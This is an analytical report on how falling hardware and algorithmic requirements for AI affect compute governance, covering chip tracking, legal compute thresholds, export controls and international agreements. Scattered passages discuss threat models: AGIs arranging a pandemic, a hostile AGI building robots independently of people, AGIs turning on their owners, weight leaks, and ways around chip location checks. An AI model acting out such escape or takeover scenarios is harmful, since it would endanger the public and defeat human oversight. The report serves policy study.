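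Only improvements in algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a given ability. By Byrnes's guesses, that compute fell 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. The price of a FLOP falls more slowly. Byrnes uses an estimate that a dollar buys 30% more FLOP each year, while *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a doubling every two years. Training compute and chip prices together determine who can build a model from scratch. Using a copy of a finished model depends on the cost of running it, which can't be inferred from GPT-2's training cost.

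### The price of an answer

Running costs have fallen fastest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates on five benchmarks in maths, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question, 725 times less.

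The price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, not from models needing less hardware. A commenter on their article adds that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, which also lowers prices.

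*The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper by Hans Gundlach's group, tries to remove these effects by including only open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. This leaves an improvement of about threefold a year. The difference matters a great deal to someone with a fixed amount of hardware, because over three years 13-fold a year compounds to about 2,200-fold, while threefold a year compounds to 27-fold.

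Byrnes thinks most of the threefold gain comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took 3% as much compute to train, but developers had to train the larger model first. If Byrnes is right, small models keep improving largely because big ones do, and a limit on the biggest models would eventually slow the small ones' improvement too.

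### Training compute for a given ability

The best current estimate for training alone, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls tenfold each year. This includes the training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text. The estimate is very uncertain, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold a year.

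Published estimates of how fast AI is becoming more efficient range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Progress is hard to measure because companies often keep their training compute secret and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a trend. The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, finds 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the post objects that the result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. Such models are easy to match with much less compute, so 60-fold is a poor measure of progress in the best methods, though it may still describe how quickly others can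 catch up with a leader that uses compute inefficiently.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, according to Epoch AI. Ten H100s running at full speed could supply that much in about a year. The model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31% with some 60 times as much training compute. This implies that the compute needed fell about sevenfold a year over those 26 months, or slightly faster after accounting for the higher score. However, the comparison favors the newer model, because GPQA Diamond is a science exam that rewards reasoning more than breadth of knowledge. OpenAI also had much larger models that could help produce training data, which a group starting from nothing would lack.

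### Gains that grow with scale

A tenfold improvement every year would compound to a millionfold improvement between GPT-2 in 2019 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. The two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Better data probably accounts for much of the gain. Another explanation, from Gundlach and colleagues, is that some inventions save more compute the more of it a developer uses.

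They began with a small transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Multiplying the separate savings suggested a 21.7-fold improvement over the older LSTM design, but a model with all the changes at once was only 7.9 times more efficient because the improvements overlapped. Published estimates for other inventions and for better data bring the total to about 76-fold, far short of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

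Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the curves continue to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for 2023, an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. The Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters against data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any size contribute a factor of 2.6. Together these multiply efficiency by about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

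Byrnes uses an imaginary case to show why this makes yearly rates misleading. Suppose everyone switched to transformers in 2018 and invented nothing afterwards, but kept building bigger models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as the models grew, the usual method would record tenfold algorithmic progress since 2018. Yet training a model of a given ability would take as much compute in 2025 as in 2018. So part of the measured progress may not reduce the compute that smaller groups need to match today's abilities.

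Small developers also get less from each such invention. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms might have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from hardware. Small developers may also overlook a promising idea, since it can look unimpressive until someone tries it at scale. This counts against Byrnes's expectation that researchers with toy models will find the next breakthrough, at least if that breakthrough behaves like past improvements to LLMs.

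But a single RTX 4090 can do 10¹⁶ FLOP in two minutes, and ten H100s could reach the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 15 days. The owner of ten H100s could therefore benefit from nearly everything in the 3,360-fold total, missing only gains that appear at much greater scale. DeepSeek-V3 may be an example of such gains, since its most effective innovations work best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* The model's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, but ten GPUs would still have needed 32 years.

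The exact numbers depend on a long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might close some of the gap. There is much stronger evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale than that it reaches 352-fold.

Byrnes relies heavily on their results. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has guessed that efficiency grows fourfold a year, but Byrnes doesn't believe this and suspects that it counts some hardware gains twice. Byrnes also says he wrote the post quickly and is "not remotely an expert". A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objects that he leaves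 out training by human feedback and by trial and error, which let a small model match a larger one that lacks them. The commenter's broader definition is more useful for governance, because the concern there is how much compute it takes to get a dangerous ability by any means.

Byrnes is mainly interested in what happens after a new kind of AI appears. He takes the history of LLMs as weak evidence that researchers quickly get close to the most efficient version of any method. If so, a brain-like algorithm would not stay expensive for long. But LLMs would also have little left to gain from better learning algorithms, so a small group would have to rely on better data or on copying larger models.

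The table applies each rate to a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take ten H100s about 3,200 years today. It shows how long it would be before ten H100s could train an equally capable model in one year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core algorithm only | 1.3-fold | 31 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 7 years |
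| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 80% range | 2-fold to 50-fold | 2 to 12 years |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 3 years |

### More developers, and stronger leaders

When training gets cheaper, the largest developers benefit too. Pilz and colleagues call the fall in the cost of a given performance the *access effect*, because more people can then afford it. The rise in what a given budget will buy is the *performance effect*. In their notation, an investment of *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, and the performance of the resulting model is

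*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *f*ₕ stands for the price of hardware and *f*ₐ for the efficiency of algorithms. Both functions rise over time, so the same *p* takes fewer dollars and the same *i* produces a better model.

Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion today, and the cost falls tenfold each year. One developer spends $1 billion on each model, a second spends $10 million, and a third spends $100,000.

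| Year | Cost of the dangerous ability | Developers who can afford it | Cost today of what $1 billion will buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | The largest | $1 billion |
| 2 | $10 million | The largest two | $100 billion |
| 4 | $100,000 | All three | $10 trillion |

The smallest developer gets the ability four years after the largest, which by then can train a model 10,000 times more expensive. If efficiency gains grow with scale, the largest developer pulls further ahead. Its budget is also likely to grow, which the example ignores. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers will usually discover dangerous abilities first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare.

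Their lead can still become unimportant in practice. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further improvement has little practical value. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, and anyone who needed only 93% did not need the leaders' better models. If a certain level of ability is enough to design a pandemic virus, the access effect determines how many people have that ability.

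### Open-weight models

Most people will never need to train a model, because some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight models had similar lags when they came out, at 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

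Other measures give somewhat longer lags. On Epoch AI's index, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, with a gap of 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for hacking and about 7 months for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs.

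Developers may also train their models to do well on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. The benchmarks with secret questions are probably the better guide. All these figures count from the date a company released its model, so they leave out the time it spent using the model privately.

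Downloading a model doesn't make it easy to run. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Even compressed to four bits each, these take up 1.4 TB, which would fill the memory of 58 RTX 4090s. Ten H100s have only 800 GB, but that is already enough to hold Amazon Ergo, which matches the best proprietary model of June 2026. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters would take up 550 GB at four bits each.

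### Models that fit on one card

The lag is longer for models that run on a single gaming card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for Nvidia's RTX 5090, the successor to the RTX 4090, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost less than $2,500. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% scored by OpenAI's o1, the leading model of December 2024.

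If the same lag of 6 to 12 months held, a gaming card could match the best public model of December 2026 between June and December 2027. Epoch AI warns that the practical lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag for open models was about 1.8 times as long when the questions were secret. If the gaming card's lag grew by the same factor, it would be 11 to 22 months, and the card would match that model between November 2027 and October 2028.

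By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters in June 2023. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 did slightly better on GPQA Diamond and in a ranking based on users' votes, with 27 billion parameters, 67 times fewer. Kimi K3 would have to shrink by a similar factor to fit on an RTX 4090.

It may be harder to repeat, because GPT-4 came from a time when developers used parameters less efficiently, and a card with 24 GB of memory can't hold more than 24 GB of knowledge, however well the model is trained. Even at one bit per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 350 GB, so compression alone won't be enough. The missing knowledge might not matter for reasoning problems, where a small model can think for longer or look things up. It would matter more for work that depends on remembering thousands of obscure facts at once. Byrnes estimates that a person remembers up to 100 GB, which suggests that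 24 GB might be too little for a human expert's knowledge, though an LLM may need a different amount.

Matching a benchmark score is also easier than doing a job. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article points out that real tasks require retries, checking and often a person's approval, and expects the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark answer. An AI that works for days has to keep a record of what it has done, which takes up memory on the card that the model also needs. A data centre can also run thousands of copies of the same model at once.

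The lag might instead shorten if AI begins to speed up AI research. Epoch AI considers this plausible but uncertain, partly because researchers may need more compute to make the next improvements work. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that attempts to hold back algorithms without limiting compute are likely to fail.

Progress on gaming cards also depends on large developers continuing to publish small models. These models need little compute to run because their developers use so much to train them. According to Epoch AI, recent open-weight models were trained on around 400 tokens per parameter, about 20 times what the Chinchilla rule recommends. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a 32-billion-parameter model trained at that ratio needs about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten H100s would take eight years to train it, and Colossus 2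 would take less than half an hour.

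## When low requirements defeat compute governance

Chip controls weaken gradually as the amount of hardware needed for AGI falls. More people can afford the hardware, each installation is harder to find, and a smaller leak of chips is enough to supply someone governments want to stop.

### Four sizes of cluster

In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents. At a steady growth rate, the stock would reach about 40 million at the end of 2026. Most of these chips are easy to find. In an interview in Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the team behind AI 2027 and AI 2040: Plan A, estimated that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare to each other. The remaining 1% of the 2026 stock would be about 400,000 H100-equivalents.

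| H100-equivalents needed | Cost to install | Who could own that many | Clusters that 1% of the stock would make | What chip tracking could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | Millions of people and firms | 400,000 | Almost nothing |
| 16 | $800,000 | Tens of thousands of organisations, perhaps more | 25,000 | Help investigators after an incident |
| 1,000 | $50 million | One or two thousand organisations | 400 | License most owners, but miss determined ones |
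| 100,000 | $5 billion | A few dozen companies and governments | 4 | Find nearly every site and inspect it |

The costs are scaled from the chip engineer's earlier figure of $50 million for 960 cards. The numbers of owners are rough guesses at how many could afford those costs.

Tracking works best in the bottom row. Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10% and the Chinese company DeepSeek about 1%, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation. In March 2025, 1% of the world's stock was 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 85 megawatts at Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing. That is close to the size of site that Epoch AI tracks.

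A cluster of 1,000 chips draws less than a megawatt, so a government would have to rely on sales records to find it, and those have large gaps. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is enough for six clusters of 100,000 or 660 clusters of 1,000.

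Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers. Investigators could use a register of chips to find out who had bought them, but there would be too many legitimate owners to watch them all. If AGI needed only one H100-equivalent, the register would no longer be useful either, because six RTX 4090s can do the same matrix arithmetic. In early 2023, months after the card's launch, Byrnes noted that people had apparently bought 130,000 of them, mostly for gaming PCs.

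Byrnes's prediction that tens of thousands of actors will be able to train ASI from scratch fits the row for 16. If one gaming card is enough, millions of people will have the hardware, so he presumably expects skill or interest to limit the number of actors.

### A lifetime run and the legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's frontier AI law of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. At Byrnes's upper bound for the brain, twenty years of experience would take 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, far below both thresholds. The table also gives the time each run would take on 16 H100s working at full speed.

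| Brain's computing speed | FLOP in 20 years | Compared with the EU threshold | Compared with California's | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10²² | 160 times below | 1,600 times below | 46 days |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10²³ | 16 times below | 160 times below | 15 months |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 6 times above | 1.6 times below | 126 years |

Sixteen H100s would need 20 years to reach the EU threshold and 200 years to reach California's, so neither threshold would cover a run they could finish in a reasonable time.

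This is partly deliberate. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues see it as an advantage that thresholds spare small companies, universities and individual researchers. They also warn that new algorithms could greatly reduce the compute an advanced model needs. They recommend updating thresholds regularly and using them only to decide which models deserve a closer look.

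Updating the threshold would help if the required compute fell gradually. But a threshold low enough to include the 46-day run would be about a fifth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and many harmless models would exceed it. Epoch AI warns that even at 10²³ FLOP, the number of published models could easily be four times its projections, which cover only notable models. A brain-like AGI would be dangerous because of its learning algorithm, which the FLOP count doesn't reveal. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable, but it first has to know that the model exists.

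Other American rules have a similar gap. New York and Illinois have joined California in passing laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 scaled its requirements to the developer's size. One of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, said it focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

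*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two stronger proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced one. If duties scale with a developer's size, a small group has the lightest ones, however capable its AI. Requiring approval before release would not cover a group that keeps its AGI to itself.

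### Whether stronger AGIs protect people from weaker ones

Limits on big clusters would still affect the balance of power, because large, hopefully responsible organisations could run far more capable AGIs than a group with 16 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that an American national project could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents, about 1.7 million times as many.

Byrnes answers that some dangers depend on an AGI's absolute ability. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he guesses that one or a few AGIs as good at science as John von Neumann could probably arrange the release of a new pandemic virus. Stronger AGIs elsewhere would prevent this only if their owners used them to make the world safer in advance. He doubts they would, and gives the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Plenty of clever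 people and powerful institutions could work to ban it, but most aren't trying, some have tried and failed, and a few are making the problem worse.

The gain-of-function example shows that power doesn't guarantee protection, but it may be too pessimistic about AGI. Respected scientists defend gain-of-function research, but nobody would defend a stranger's AGI that was trying to start an epidemic. An AGI that designed a virus would still need materials, equipment and someone to do the laboratory work. Governments can watch for those without knowing where the AGI is running.

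Byrnes's argument works best for attacks that need to succeed only once. Relative ability matters more in contests that go on for years, such as trade, war and much of computer security. In computer security, a defender with better AI may find and fix a flaw before an attacker finds it. Even if chip controls no longer prevented small groups from doing great harm, they could still influence which country or company became dominant.

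### Whether the first AGI needs a big cluster

The first AGI may be so inefficient that it can barely run on the world's biggest cluster. Governments that control such clusters would then control it, and by the time AGI can run on 16 chips, they may have advice from aligned AGIs.

How long that would take depends on how quickly engineers improve the method. If the first AGI needs 100,000 H100-equivalents and the requirement then falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for LLM training, it would reach 16 in just under four years. At threefold a year, it would take eight years. Byrnes forecasts AGI on a gaming PC about three years after the method becomes widely known. Getting from 100,000 to 16 in that time would take an 18-fold improvement every year.

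Byrnes doubts that the first AGI would need a giant cluster. Researchers experiment far more on small clusters than on huge ones, and a start-up or university could find an algorithm that improves much faster with compute than today's do. Its inventors might then try to reach human level on the machines they already had, because moving to a giant cluster could take longer. They would have to rewrite the program to run in parallel on thousands of chips and persuade investors to pay for it.

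This is plausible for an algorithm that already works well on a few chips. But many improvements to LLMs looked unimpressive until somebody tried them at scale, and a group with promising first results would have a strong incentive to rent more hardware. Renting 1,000 H100s at $2.40 an hour each costs about $400,000 a week. So cloud companies could still give governments some warning, even if the inventors never owned a data centre.

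Byrnes adds that having AGI advisers later is no reason to put off thinking about what comes next. If chip controls work for only four to eight years after the first AGI, governments have that long to prepare for AGI on ordinary hardware. They get this time only if the controls are already in place when the first AGI arrives.

### The cost of finding the algorithm

Limits on large clusters could delay the discovery of the algorithm by years if finding it takes many experiments. If the search took the equivalent of 1,000 full training runs at 6.3 × 10²² FLOP each, 16 H100s would need 126 years, 1,000 would need two years, and 100,000 would need about a week.

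But researchers who publish their results can share the work. If 10,000 groups had 16 H100s each, together they could do the computation for those 1,000 runs in five days. In practice they would need much longer, because they would duplicate experiments and leave many failures unpublished, but even if they wasted 99% of their effort, they would finish in about fifteen months.

The search also has to succeed only once, so chip controls would do most of their good before anyone publishes the algorithm.

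### Leaked weights

Suppose instead that training an AGI takes as much compute as Holden Karnofsky expects, so that only a few closely watched companies can do it. Byrnes thinks this would make little difference. He expects the trained weights to end up on the dark web eventually, and he thinks fine-tuning a copy (training it a little more for a new purpose) is about as risky as training from scratch but needs far less compute.

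Weights could also spread without a leak if companies publish them, as some LLM developers do. Governments could forbid developers to publish an AGI's weights, but would then have to rely on the developers' security to prevent leaks.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander describes how strict that security could be. Guards would search people for USB drives, and each data centre's outside connection would be so slow that sending out the weights would take decades. Whether this is practical depends on the AGI's size. If it takes up 100 GB, Byrnes's revised limit on what a person remembers, a twenty-year delay limits the connection to about 160 bytes a second. At about four bytes per token and ten tokens a second, only four AGIs could write to the outside world at human speed. If the AGI takes up 100 TB, the limit is a thousand times higher, enough for 4,000 AGIs. An AGI that needs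 little memory would therefore be harder to guard without making it nearly useless.

After an AGI leaks, only the hardware needed to run it matters. If Byrnes is right, one gaming graphics card or a handful of them will be enough. If an AGI must store one byte for every synapse, a thief would need as much memory as 1,250 H100s have, and the authorities might still notice hardware on that scale.

Legislators have tried to cover fine-tuning. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to a covered model that someone had fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. Sixteen H100s would take 60 years to do that much computation. The kind of AGI Byrnes expects might have no separate fine-tuning stage to regulate, because it would keep learning for as long as it ran. Its owner could change what it did by giving it new experiences or a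 different reward function.

### Whether defences can keep up

The number of people who can build or copy an AGI affects how good everyone else's defences must be. If each of *n* groups has an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose *p* is one in 100,000. With 30 groups, about as many as could each own 100,000 H100-equivalents, the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.03%. With 2,000 groups it is 2%, and with 20,000 it is 18%. For 20,000 groups to pose the same risk as 30, defences would have to stop all but about one in 670 disasters.

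The groups' chances wouldn't be independent. If they all used the same published algorithm and it had a flaw that made AGIs turn on their owners, many could fail in the same way. Since Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write a safe reward function, he would expect *p* to be far higher than one in 100,000. In that case, even 30 groups would be too many, and limiting the number of groups would mainly give people more time to solve the technical problem.

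Large developers will usually discover dangerous abilities first, as Pilz and colleagues argue, and could use their lead to strengthen defences. With LLMs, that lead might last for months or years. If brain-like AGI turns into ASI as quickly as Byrnes expects, there will be little time to develop new defences. Defences that work against people as well as AIs, such as better protection against epidemics, can be developed before anyone discovers those abilities.

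Low hardware requirements would also make a hostile AGI less dependent on people. If controlling a single robot took 10,000 high-end GPUs, an AGI could hardly manage without the people who run power stations and make chips, which would give it a reason not to wipe out humanity. Byrnes thinks that if one chip were enough, a single robot with a solar panel might build a second robot from salvaged car parts, and the two could then build more. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of AGIs by the time anyone knows how to make one. If each AGI needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, today's 40 million H100-equivalents could perform enough operations per second for 400 million.

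### Chips already sold

Someone who finds a better algorithm can immediately run it on chips that other people bought for something else. This existing stock of chips is called the hardware overhang, or compute overhang. Some people conclude that it would be safer to invent AGI early, while there are fewer chips, because fewer groups could then use it and its effects would spread more slowly. Byrnes quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, making this argument in 2023.

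Byrnes argues that inventing AGI a few years earlier would not have kept it scarce, because he estimates that the 10 million H100-equivalents that existed in March 2025 could already have run 100 million AGIs. Earlier invention would also have left less time to work out how to make AGI safe.

This reply depends on his estimate being right. If each AGI needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same stock could have run only 100,000 AGIs. The stock forecast for December 2027, 100 million H100-equivalents, could run a million, and that tenfold increase might matter a lot to anyone trying to control AGI.

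Kokotajlo worries about a newer form of the problem. If the United States and China paused AI development but kept building data centres, and their agreement then collapsed, they could race faster, with ten or even a hundred times more computing power than before. His team proposes that the countries destroy the data centres built since the agreement if it breaks down. Byrnes's reply doesn't settle this worry, because a large project could still go faster with more chips even if AGI needed only a few. But destroying new data centres wouldn't stop everyone else from running an algorithm that needs little compute on the chips they already had.

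### A secret state project

Plan A assumes that each side will try to cheat. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could secretly keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. Its median estimate for a secret project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Colossus 2 has.

A reader objected that this much compute would be plenty for brain-like AGI. If each brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about one H100, it could run 1.5 million minds at human speed. Such a project could raise one simulated brain at 100 times human speed, giving it 25 years of experience in three months. It could then make 10,000 copies and train each in a different subject. Running all the copies at that speed would take the equivalent of a million H100s, which is within the roughly 1.5 million available.

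One of Plan A's authors replied that this consideration supports the plan. A secret project can copy other people's algorithms but not their chips. The agreement is therefore meant to slow algorithmic progress and have AI improve mainly through more computing power, which the secret project lacks and the honest ones have. The 1.5 million figure also leaves out the chance that somebody detects the project. In the plan's account of a Chinese attempt, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while AI research elsewhere uses around 100 million. Alexander reports that a project with the hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

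The reply is convincing if progress depends on computing power as much as it has with LLMs. But the reader also asked what would stop the secret project from rediscovering the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to develop, and chip tracking can't prevent that. Even at Cannell's 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 1.5 million H100s could do the arithmetic for twenty years of learning in 12 hours. A project that large would have enough hardware on any of these estimates, but it would still need the algorithm.

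Detection would also have to be almost perfect. If inspectors missed only one in ten thousand of the 1.5 million, the project would still have 150 H100-equivalents, more than nine times the 16 that could finish Byrnes's training run in 46 days. Alexander agrees that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, countries can no longer make agreements that don't rely on trust, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He expects to have a few decades before this becomes pressing, but if Byrnes is right, it could happen within about three years of someone publishing the algorithm.

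## Limits on owning and using data-centre chips

Governments control which countries can buy data-centre chips. Three detailed proposals would go much further and control who may own such chips, or how much computing they may do, in every country. All three assume that dangerous AI needs large clusters, but some of their rules could still be useful even if that assumption is wrong.

### The law in December 2026

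The main American rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which took effect on 15 January 2026. The bureau, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, used to presume it would refuse applications to sell powerful AI chips to China or Macau. It now reviews applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. To qualify, a chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000. Total processing performance is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H100's is about 15,800 (989 × 16).

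To sell a chip to China and Macau, the exporter must meet a long list of conditions. The total processing power it sells there can't exceed half of what American customers have received in the same product, and the sales can't delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The buyer must screen its customers so that military users can't rent the chips remotely. A buyer that rents out the chips needs the bureau's permission to give an undisclosed customer model weights trained on them.

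By default, the bureau still refuses applications to send these chips to China from other countries, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). In a separate proclamation, President Trump put a 25% duty on some US imports of similar chips. The duty raises their price but doesn't restrict who can own them.

Congress is close to tightening the export rules. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three bills on chips. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips, and the MATCH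 Act would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. The House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), so the measures will probably become law.

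The Chip Security Act comes closest to the register of chips that many plans for compute governance require. But the version a House committee passed in March covers only chips exported to a foreign country or moved within one, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a way of detecting smuggled chips, and could choose between methods such as periodic audits and electronic location checks. Rehman objects that owners who know when the auditors are coming can move the chips first.

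The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

In an electronic location check, a server sends a message to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers narrow the location further. However, someone who extracts the key can fake the location, and a chip that its owner has disconnected won't reply at all. If a chip didn't reply, inspectors would have a reason to look for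 it but wouldn't know where it was.

In October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would apply to companies and people who send these technologies abroad, but not to anything already public through papers or open-source releases. Neither the Chinese draft nor the American rules limit how many chips a company may own in its own country, although the American rules leave Chinese companies with fewer to buy.

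### The 16-chip agreement

The strictest of the three proposals comes from the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, the research institute whose estimates of algorithmic progress appeared earlier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards ASI, potentially for decades. Their rules for training a new AI depend on how much compute it takes:

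- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train at all.

Under a separate rule on hardware, anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would then check whether each facility was running existing AIs, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. At first they would need constant physical access to the chips, but tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips could later do some of this work.

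This kind of monitoring looks achievable for data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One method would require them to design special verification hardware and install it there.

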